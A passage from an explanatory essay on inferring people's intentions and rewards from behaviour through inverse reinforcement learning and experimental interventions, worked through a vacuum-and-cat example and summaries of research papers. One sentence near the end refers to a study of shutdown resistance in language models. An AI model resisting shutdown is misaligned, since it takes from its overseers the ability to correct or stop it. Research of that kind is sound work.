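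If the cat is still there when the floor is clean, the learner can find out about k, but the threshold changes because it depends on the effort still to come rather than the effort of the whole job. Suppose each minute of noise has a 10 percent chance of driving the cat out. Another minute is then worth 0.1 × k − 0.05, so the person keeps the machine running if k is above 0.5. A learner that used the old threshold of 1 would overestimate how much a person with k = 0.7 wants the cat out.

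A person may also continue for a reason the learner overlooks. If the cat comes back as soon as the room is quiet, someone who wants to keep it out may leave the machine on. The test requires the cat's absence to be guaranteed, but here it still depends on what the person does next.

Someone may also stop at an outcome that is only a sign of the one they intended. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) points out that a return to normal temperature and a falling white blood cell count often support a doctor's decision to stop antibiotics. The doctor probably didn't prescribe the antibiotics to lower the patient's temperature, which mainly indicates whether the infection is clearing. A learner could check this in hospital records by looking for patients whose fever came down because of a different drug. If their doctors continued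 the antibiotics, a normal temperature was not the goal.

### What the person retries

When the filter is clogged, vacuuming drives the cat out but leaves the dust. Someone who wanted a clean floor will probably empty the filter and vacuum again, while someone who wanted the cat out can put the vacuum away. Since the cat has already left, a second run is worth c − 1 (if emptying the filter takes no effort), so a person who retries must have c > 1.

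Giving up is weaker evidence about what the person intended. Suppose the cat sleeps through the noise, and the person concludes that another run would have only a 10 percent chance of waking it. If k = 3, that run is worth 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 to them, so they switch the machine off even though waking the cat is their only goal. The learner should therefore check whether the person tries to wake the cat in other ways, such as shaking a box of treats in the hallway.

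Toddlers can already use failures in this way. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to perform acts and failed. Comparison groups saw either the full act or a control demonstration. Meltzoff found that children could infer the intended act from the failed attempts alone. In one task, a person appears to try to pull the ends off a dumbbell and fails. The children then pull the ends off, but they do not imitate a mechanical device.

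*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a later version of the task. An experimenter tries to drop a string of beads into a cup, slide a tube into a slightly wider one, and stack two cups, failing three times at each. The child then gets the objects and scores a point for each act they complete.

A learner that judged goals by how often each outcome occurred would wrongly conclude that the adult in these tasks wanted the dumbbell to stay in one piece. The children must have relied on an assumption of their own, for example that a person who strains at something is trying to change it. This is the kind of "normative assumption" that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. The result with the mechanical device suggests that the children apply it to people but not to everything that moves.

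### The same person in several environments

Sometimes two recordings differ throughout, for example because the person moved house or bought a quieter machine between them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives conditions under which two such recordings determine the reward. The analysis assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it chooses much like a Boltzmann-rational person who looks ahead.

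As in Skalse and colleagues' description of the feasible set, a single environment lets us pick any number v(s) for the long-run value of each state. Exactly one reward then produces both the observed policy and those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the weight of the bonus for variety. We cannot tell from the policy alone whether the agent likes what it is doing now or where its action leads.

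A second environment with the same reward gives a second equation of this form for every state and action. Setting the two right-hand sides equal removes the unknown reward and leaves linear equations for the values in both environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if these equations determine the values up to a constant. They call such a pair "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potential-based shaping. Identification fails if we can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second so that the two shaped rewards are equal.

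*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition a computer can check. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the equations include 2n − 1 independent ones.

Suppose dust settles every night, so that the only state is whether the cat is in or out. If a person vacuums, the noise makes the cat move out from the next day on and stay away. Two people have γ = 0.75 and λ = 1, and each gets a reward of −1 for vacuuming. The first wants the cat out and gets a reward of about 2.8 for each day it is away. The second strongly dislikes having a dusty cat, and gets about 1.2 for a day with the cat in a clean room, about −1.8 for a day with the cat in a dusty room, and 0 for a day without the cat.

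| Person | Loud machine, cat in | Loud machine, cat out | Silent machine, cat in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cat out | vacuums on 88% of days | 27% | 27% |
| Wants no dusty cat | vacuums on 88% of days | 27% | 88% |

A recording with a silent machine can separate these two people, which no amount of footage with the loud machine can do. It also rules out every other reward that depends on the state and action, except those that differ from the true reward only by a constant. With two states and two actions, comparing the machines gives four equations. Two of them coincide, so three are independent, which is the 2 × 2 − 1 that the theorem requires.

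If dust stays until someone removes it, the room again has its original four states, and the learner needs seven independent equations. The loud and silent machines provide only five, because neither ever leads to a dusty room. The learner may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that two recordings suffice to predict behaviour in a third environment exactly when observing the person there would add nothing further about the reward. By their condition, the loud and silent machines are enough to predict what the person would do with a machine that scares the cat only half the time, but not with one that has a clogged filter, which could leave a dusty room without a cat.

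Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on simulated agents. On a grid of 100 squares, moves went astray at random, with a noise level of 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. This difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. But they also prove that no number of environments identifies the reward if some state variable evolves unaffected by the agent's actions or the other variables. If the weather is part of the state, for instance, we can't learn how much the person likes rain in general, because they can't change it. In a grid with wind, recordings from four environments with different winds still allowed accurate predictions for a new wind.

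It also helps to know which features the reward depends on. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the equations had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the reward became exactly identifiable once the learner knew it was a weighted sum of three given features. The original living room is an easy case of this kind. With one choice a day and a known β, the learner can infer c + k from the choices made with the loud machine and c from those made with the silent one.

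Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to help much. Cao and colleagues note that the equations may then greatly magnify errors in the estimated policy. Suppose the new machine is only slightly quieter and still drives the cat out on 90 percent of days. The log-odds of vacuuming at β = 1 change from c + k − 1 to c + 0.9k − 1, so the learner must multiply the difference by 10 to get k. For a person with c = 3 and k = 0, the standard error of k after 1,000 days with each machine is about 1.4, compared with 0.14 if the new machine is silent.

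Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers two agents in the same environment who differ in patience, but only if the learner knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors had a unique reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40 percent of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks, so a unique reward can still be wrong.

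Most of these results assume several experts who share a reward, which is a strong assumption to make about different people. Rolland and colleagues point out that a single expert also counts if the environment changes while the reward stays fixed and the expert adapts to the changes. A household robot might realistically encounter this case.

### Conditions for treating a natural change as an intervention

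A clean morning can stand in for a cleaning service under four conditions:

- It happens often enough to appear in the recording.
- The person notices it before deciding whether to vacuum.
- The person's goals are the same as on other days.
- Nothing else that affects the decision changes along with it.

As with deliberate interventions, we can't learn why a person vacuums if they haven't looked at the floor. The condition on goals can fail even if the person is observant. Suppose the floor is clean in the morning mainly when guests are coming, because someone has mopped for them, and one guest is allergic to cats. The person's k is normally 0 but rises to 3 on those days, so they vacuum the clean floor. The learner correctly infers that k was above 1 that morning, but wrongly assumes that this person always wants the cat out.

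The last condition fails if the floor starts clean only on days when a hired cleaner has been, and the cleaner's machine has already driven out the cat. The floor is then clean and the cat is gone, so vacuuming is worth 1 less than doing nothing, whether the person cares about the floor or the cat. At β = 1, the person vacuums on 27 percent of these days. A learner whose camera shows only the floor would see vacuuming drop from 88 to 27 percent when the floor is clean. It would conclude that c = 3 and k = 0, even if the truth were c = 0 and k = 3.

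The learner needs days when the cat sleeps through the cleaner's visit, so that one outcome occurs without the other. Without such days, more visits by the cleaner don't help, and a camera that shows the whole room would reveal the mistake but wouldn't correct it.

### Estimating the results of choices nobody made

So far, the learner has had access to what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. In a hospital, it would have to estimate this from the records. Bica and colleagues estimate it with a method called counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning. A model uses a patient's history to predict what would happen under each possible treatment. The method then treats the doctor's reward as a weighted sum of these predicted outcomes, and looks for weights under which the best policy would produce outcomes similar to those of the doctor's policy.

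Predicting the outcomes requires three assumptions. A patient's recorded outcome must be the one that the treatment they received would produce (consistency). Every treatment must have some chance of being chosen at each step (positivity). The records must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome (no hidden confounders).

Bica and colleagues first simulated 10,000 patients whose doctor gave tumour size a weight of −0.3 and side effects a weight of −0.7. Their method recovered these weights better than the alternatives, and its policy matched 81.8 percent of the doctor's choices, compared with 77.8 percent for the next best method. They then applied the method to records of 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature got the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. This ranking agrees with medical guidelines. The policy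 matched 83.4 percent of the doctors' choices.

The "what if" in this method is what would have happened to the patient without the antibiotics, whereas a test of intention is about whether the doctor would still have prescribed them if the fever had been going to pass anyway. To get from the first to the second, the learner needs the weights on the predicted outcomes, and it can find them only if those outcomes vary separately. In the original living room they never do, so the method would have no basis for dividing the weight between the floor and the cat. Real patients vary more, and some have a fever with a normal white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues claim only to describe how doctors effectively behave, not how they reason.

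The assumption that there are no hidden confounders is the hardest to defend. Suppose the noise drives out the cat only when the cat is awake, and the person can see whether it is awake but the camera doesn't record this. Someone with c = 0 and k = 3 who always picks the better option vacuums only on days when the cat is awake. If that is half of all days, the recording shows that vacuuming always works and that the person vacuums half the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices would conclude that c + k − 1 = 0, meaning the person hardly cares whether they vacuum. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that inverse reinforcement learning can work from observational data when there is no unobserved confounding, and gives an example in which confounding makes it fail.

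Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the experts chose nearly optimally and estimate how much unrecorded information would explain their choices. Their method fits one reward to all the records, then looks in each episode for the smallest adjustment to that reward that makes the recorded actions look optimal.

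They tested this on treatment decisions for intensive care patients with low blood pressure. When the learner knew only the time step, the shared reward matched 55 percent of the decisions, and the average adjustment needed to explain the rest had a size of 13.7. With all the recorded features, the shared reward matched 63 percent and the adjustment shrank to 5.6. In both cases, the adjusted reward matched about 90 percent of the decisions. A large adjustment therefore suggests that doctors may have seen something the data omit. It doesn't show what they saw, and if the doctors were simply making mistakes, the method would count the mistakes as missing information.

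With hidden confounders, the data generally don't determine the results of actions that the demonstrator did not take, so *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that a policy reaches a given goal. For the person with the sleepy cat, a bound like this would keep a robot from assuming that the noise always works, but the robot still wouldn't know why the person leaves the machine in the cupboard on half the days.

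## Intervening on the demonstrator's environment

A learner can predict its data almost perfectly and still be wrong about which outcome matters if two outcomes always occur together in that data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how serious this problem is for simulated robots. Instead of demonstrations, their learners received pairs of trajectories with the better one marked, and searched for a reward function that gave the better trajectory a higher total reward.

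The researchers started with a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 trajectories of very different quality. They compared every pair, using the true reward to label all 52,326 comparisons. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and the researchers then trained a new robot to maximize the learned reward.

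| Task | Learned reward ranks new pairs correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the learned reward rated the bad policy above the good one, so poor training alone does not explain the robots' failures. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving it back, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements were slightly correlated with success, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

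Tien and colleagues tried some obvious remedies. Hiding irrelevant features from the learner helped a lot in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the learner needed. In a preliminary experiment, they collected new comparisons while the robot trained, adding 10 trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. The learned reward ranked new pairs well, but the robot still performed badly.

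Comparisons between recorded days in the living room would have the same problem. A learner could rank a day with a clean floor and no cat above a day with a dusty floor and a cat, and be right every time, without learning anything about k. To learn about k, it needs days with a clean floor and a cat, or a dusty floor and no cat, which an experimenter can create.

### Recovering the reward from three conditions

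Suppose the person has c = 3, k = 0.5 and β = 1. They like a clean floor and mildly enjoy having the cat out of the way. An experimenter records how often they vacuum in the ordinary room, then hires the cleaning service for a while, and then asks the neighbour to take the cat.

| Condition | Log-odds of vacuuming | Value | Vacuums on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | β(c + k − 1) | 2.5 | 92.4% of days |
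| Floor clean in any case | β(k − 1) | −0.5 | 37.8% of days |
| Cat out in any case | β(c − 1) | 2 | 88.1% of days |

Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives βc = 3, and subtracting the third from the first gives βk = 0.5, so β(c + k) = 3.5. The log-odds in the ordinary room are β(c + k) − β = 2.5, so β = 1, c = 3 and k = 0.5. The footage alone gave one equation with three unknowns, and the two experiments supply the other two equations.

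The calculation assumes that the value of getting both outcomes is the sum of their separate values. This assumption fails for the person who only wants to keep the cat from rolling in the dust, and who gets 3 × max(C, K) − A. At β = 1, their log-odds are 2 in the ordinary room and −1 in each of the other two conditions. The formulas above then give β = 4 and c = k = 0.75, which fit all three conditions exactly but are wrong. The error shows up in a fourth condition, where the clean floor and the absent cat are both guaranteed. There the additive model predicts log-odds of −4, or vacuuming on about 2 percent of days, but the person vacuums on 27 percent.

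Even with the right model, the experimenter needs many days of data. After 100 days in each condition, the log-odds for the person with c = 3 and k = 0.5 have standard errors of about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The experimenter can then be fairly confident that c is above 1 and k is below 1, so the person intends the clean floor and the cat's departure is a side effect. The values of c and k are much less certain, because the experimenter has to divide by β to get them, and the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.5. The experimenter also can't be confident that the person likes the cat's absence at all, because the evidence for it is a difference of 0.5 between the first and third log-odds, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.5.

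Offering the person a choice between a loud and a quiet machine is a faster way to answer this last question. The log-odds of taking the loud one are βk = 0.5. After 100 such choices, the standard error is about 0.2, less than half of that from 200 days in the other two conditions.

### Searching for the reward

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it watches an agent. They distinguish two reasons why a reward can be unidentifiable. Representational unidentifiability comes from how we write the reward down, such as its units, and doesn't affect what the agent does in any environment. (They also include the case of an agent who is indifferent to everything.) Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the learner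 hasn't observed the agent there. The uncertainty about the floor and the cat is experimental.

Their first algorithm is for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. It takes a list of d states and assumes that the learner sees the agent's whole policy in each environment, that the policy is optimal, and that the reward depends only on the state. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. One environment can hold d/2 such contests, so each round halves the number of candidates.
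2. Place every other state on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1). In each state, the agent can either stay for good or accept a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent.

For the person with c = 3 and k = 0.5, the best state is "clean floor, cat out", worth 3.5, and the worst is "dusty floor, cat in", worth 0. To place "dusty floor, cat out" on the scale between them, the experimenter first offers a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the best state and a 1/2 chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 1.75 and staying is worth 0.5, so the person gambles. They also accept a 1/4 chance of the best state, worth 0.875, but refuse a 1/8 chance, worth about 0.44. The state therefore lies between 1/8 and 1/4 on the scale (its exact position is 1/7), and each further offer halves this interval.

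The number of experiments needed for an accuracy of ε grows only with log(d/ε). But the method relies on an agent that never makes mistakes. One wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, and a Boltzmann-rational person makes the most mistakes near the point of indifference, where the search converges. Amin and Singh also consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have complete control over the environment.

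Their second algorithm works with a fixed list of possible environments and a limited number of experiments. The learner keeps the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour so far. For each environment on the list, it calculates how much of this set an experiment there would rule out in the worst case, then picks the environment with the largest amount.

We can apply this rule to the two learners from the section on fitted models, which gave different probabilities that the person wanted the cat out. The first allowed both weights to be between 0 and 3, which leaves an area of 8.5 on the graph of c and k after one day of vacuuming. A clean floor would leave an area of either 6 or 2.5, so it would rule out at least 2.5. A quiet machine would rule out nothing, because this learner already assumes that k isn't negative. The second learner allowed k to be between −1 and 1, which leaves an area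 of 4. For this learner, the clean floor rules out nothing in the worst case, because k is never above 1. The quiet machine would leave either 2.5 or 1.5, so it would rule out at least 1.5. The first learner should therefore call the cleaning service (or the neighbour, which is just as good), and the second should buy a quiet machine.

Amin and Singh prove that this greedy rule is nearly optimal. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume of rewards with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

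They tested an approximate version on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the value of any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. When they used only one maze at a time, the error was always above 5, although they tried 100 mazes and several settings of the learning method.

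### Paying the person to choose differently

An experimenter who can't change the demonstrator's physical surroundings could offer money instead. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a part that the person brings to every task and a task-specific part that the learner knows. In its driving example, the first part includes courtesy to other drivers, and the second might be a reward for parking successfully.

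If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown part of the reward by changing the known part. Suppose the person has both machines and the experimenter pays a bonus of r, measured in units of effort, for using the quiet one. The person takes the quiet machine if r is greater than k. If the experimenter knows that k is between −3 and 3, they first offer the midpoint, a bonus of 0. A person with k = 0.5 takes the loud machine, so the experimenter learns that k is above 0. With a bonus of 1.5, the person takes the quiet one, so k is below 1.5. Ten offers narrow k down to an interval about 0.006 wide, again assuming that the person makes no mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are, because one demonstration can test all the states at once.

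Bonuses don't help if the room has only the loud machine. The person must then choose between both outcomes and neither, so a bonus for vacuuming, for a clean floor or for an absent cat adds a known amount to c + k − 1. The experimenter can measure c + k as precisely as they like without learning how the total divides between c and k. More generally, the paper shows that in a fixed environment, the learner can identify the reward by changing the task rewards only if the available policies differ in every direction that matters. Adding the quiet machine satisfies this condition because the person can then have a clean floor without the cat leaving.

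Amin and colleagues also analyse a learner that doesn't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing every reward that is still possible and bases its proposals on the reward at the centre. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half. With d unknown weights, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, whatever tasks it gets. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

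These theorems are about mistakes, and a learner can stop making mistakes without finding the reward. A robot that always works in the ordinary room needs at most one correction, since it can copy the person from then on. It will find out about k only if someone gives it a quiet machine, and it may well choose the wrong machine then. This seems acceptable for a household robot if the mistake is as minor as frightening the cat, but less so for a self-driving car.

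### Choosing environments by what the learner could lose

A learner may be uncertain about things that will never affect what it should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments according to how badly the learner might act in them. Their method starts with a set of possible environments, a prior over rewards and a limit on the number of rounds. In each round, the learner:

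1. draws rewards from its current posterior;
2. finds, for each environment, the policy with the smallest average loss over these rewards, where the loss under each reward is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that reward;
3. asks for a demonstration in the environment where this smallest loss is largest;
4. updates the posterior, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

Suppose the robot knows that c = 3 and thinks k is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1. In the ordinary room it should vacuum regardless of k, so its loss is zero. It also knows what to do if the floor is already clean (nothing) or the cat is already out (vacuum). If it can choose between a loud and a quiet machine, its best choice is the quiet one, which loses k whenever k is positive, for an average loss of 1/6. The robot should therefore ask the person to show which machine they would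 use. If nobody were ever going to buy a quiet machine, the loss would be zero in every room and the robot wouldn't need to ask.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest loss reaches zero, the average of the remaining rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. Unlike Amin and Singh, they don't bound the number of rounds this takes.

In the first experiment, the demonstrator walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. The learner can move obstacles and sees two trajectories in each maze. After three mazes that it chose, it found all three goals. A learner that watched the same maze three times found only the nearest goal. A learner given random mazes also failed to find all the goals, and some of those mazes were impossible to solve, so the demonstrations in them were wasted.

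For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the posterior with a few separately estimated rewards. They compared learners that each saw 50 trajectories, then trained new policies on the learned rewards in environments with no demonstrations. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

| Task | Environments chosen by expected loss | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
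|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did about as well, and most of the benefit came from having more than one environment. (In Swimmer, directly copying the expert's actions scored 130, so learning a reward isn't always the best approach.) I think these results are good evidence for varying the environment and weaker evidence for any particular way of choosing it.

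### Asking an expert what to do

Learners that copy the demonstrator without inferring a reward can also mistake one variable for another. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A system that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

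De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving study. An imitator that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with the other's 3.38.

Their remedy starts with a list of n features that might each influence the expert, giving 2^n possible combinations. They train a single neural network to imitate the expert while hiding a random selection of features each time, so that it contains an imitator for every combination. The learner can then find the right imitator in two ways. It can let the imitators act, ask the expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most, and keep the combination that best predicts the answers. Or it can have the imitators perform the task and keep the combination that earns the most reward.

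De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's response to interventions requires the correct causal graph. They report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger, a widely used method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator gets into. They also introduced a second approach, which measures imitators by their reward, because querying the expert is not always possible. For example, nobody should put a human driver in danger to see how they react. But a learner that is trying to find the reward can't use the second approach, because it has no reward to measure with.

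What the expert responds to is also different from what the expert is aiming for. The driver responds to the pedestrian in order to avoid hitting them. In the living room, asking what the person would do on a morning when the floor is already clean amounts to a guarantee test. Someone who just doesn't want the cat rolling in dust would give the same answer as someone who only wants a clean floor.

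The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs less control over the environment. It decides which observations to hide from an imitator using only the ability to set the system's initial state, without querying the expert or knowing the causal graph. Under certain assumptions, it provably never hides an observation that influences the expert. Mopping the living room overnight is an intervention on the initial state, which is often the easiest kind to arrange in a home.

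### Asking the person for reasons

It would be much easier to ask the person why they vacuum. Tien and colleagues similarly suggest, for their robots, asking people which features matter and removing the others. Answering takes a few seconds and can reveal reasons the experimenter hadn't thought of, such as the mice in the walls.

The strength of a stated reason as evidence depends on how likely people with other goals are to give the same reason. Suppose that everyone who vacuums only for the floor says so, and that four in five people who only want the cat out also say they are cleaning, out of embarrassment. The answer "I'm cleaning the floor" shifts the odds towards the floor being the goal by a factor of only 1/0.8 = 1.25. A single morning when the floor is already clean and the person doesn't vacuum shifts them by a factor of about 6 (at β = 1, with c = 3 and k = 0 against c = 0 and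 k = 3). The answer "I want the cat out" would be much stronger evidence than "I'm cleaning the floor", since hardly anyone would say it falsely.

Asking people for their reasons has other problems besides embarrassment. They may not know why they do something they have done every week for years, and may come up with a plausible reason when asked. Giving a wrong answer also takes no effort, whereas vacuuming a clean floor does. Even an honest answer that they vacuum for the sake of the floor doesn't tell a robot whether to use the loud machine or the quiet one, and neither does a verdict on intention.

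Well-chosen comparisons give more precise answers. We could ask whether the person would rather have a clean floor with the cat in the room or a dusty floor without the cat. If they answer as they act, with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the clean floor are c − k. Someone who only wants a clean floor chooses it 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for someone who only wants the cat out, so one answer shifts the odds between these two explanations by a factor of about 20. This is better than the morning with the clean floor, but only if people choose between imagined rooms as they would between real ones. A sensible experimenter would use questions to decide which experiments to run, then check the important answers against what the person does.

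### The number and cost of tests

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires searching through sets of outcomes, and n outcomes have 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets. Ten outcomes have 1,023, so testing them all would take about 39 years if each test took two weeks.

Assumptions about the reward reduce the number of conditions needed. If the values of the outcomes add up, the calculation with three conditions extends to n outcomes with n + 1 conditions: the ordinary room, and one condition for each guaranteed outcome. Ten outcomes then need 11 conditions, or 22 weeks. If pairs of outcomes can also interact, as they do for the person with the dusty cat, the experimenter has to guarantee each pair as well. Ten outcomes then need 56 conditions, or a little over two years, and the person's circumstances may change in that time. The experimenter could save time by first dropping outcomes that the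 person is unlikely to care about, but this brings back the prior assumptions that the experiments were supposed to replace.

Some outcomes are also hard to guarantee without changing something else. A recording of the machine guarantees the noise but also drives out the cat. Shutting the cat in the kitchen keeps it out of the living room, but the person may then have to listen to it scratching at the door. Compagno and Zennaro suggest using their method to study why people prefer cars to public transport. An experimenter could make buses free or more frequent for a few months, but would probably find it hard to give passengers the privacy of a car without changing anything else about the bus. An intervention can also change what a person believes or wants, as with the neighbour's remark about the terrified cat.

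Other experiments are possible but unethical. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. To test experimentally whether he intended to destroy the car, we would have to arrange for it to be destroyed anyway and see whether he still set fire to the garage. Nor should anyone block a patient's recovery to find out whether the doctor intended it. In cases like these, we have to rely on natural variation, what people say, or a model of how they choose.

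Many of these difficulties disappear if the demonstrator is a computer program. With ten outcomes there are 1,024 conditions, including the unchanged one, and an experimenter can run the program 100 times in each. That makes 102,400 runs, about as many as the study of shutdown resistance in language models reported. Restoring the program to the same starting state before each run also keeps it from remembering earlier tests or getting tired of them.

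If the demonstrator is a program, an experimenter who has saved its initial state and all the random numbers it used can run the same episode again, changing it only so that the outcome is guaranteed. They can then see whether the program still acts. This isn't possible with a person, since we can't repeat last Tuesday to see whether they would have vacuumed if the floor had been clean.
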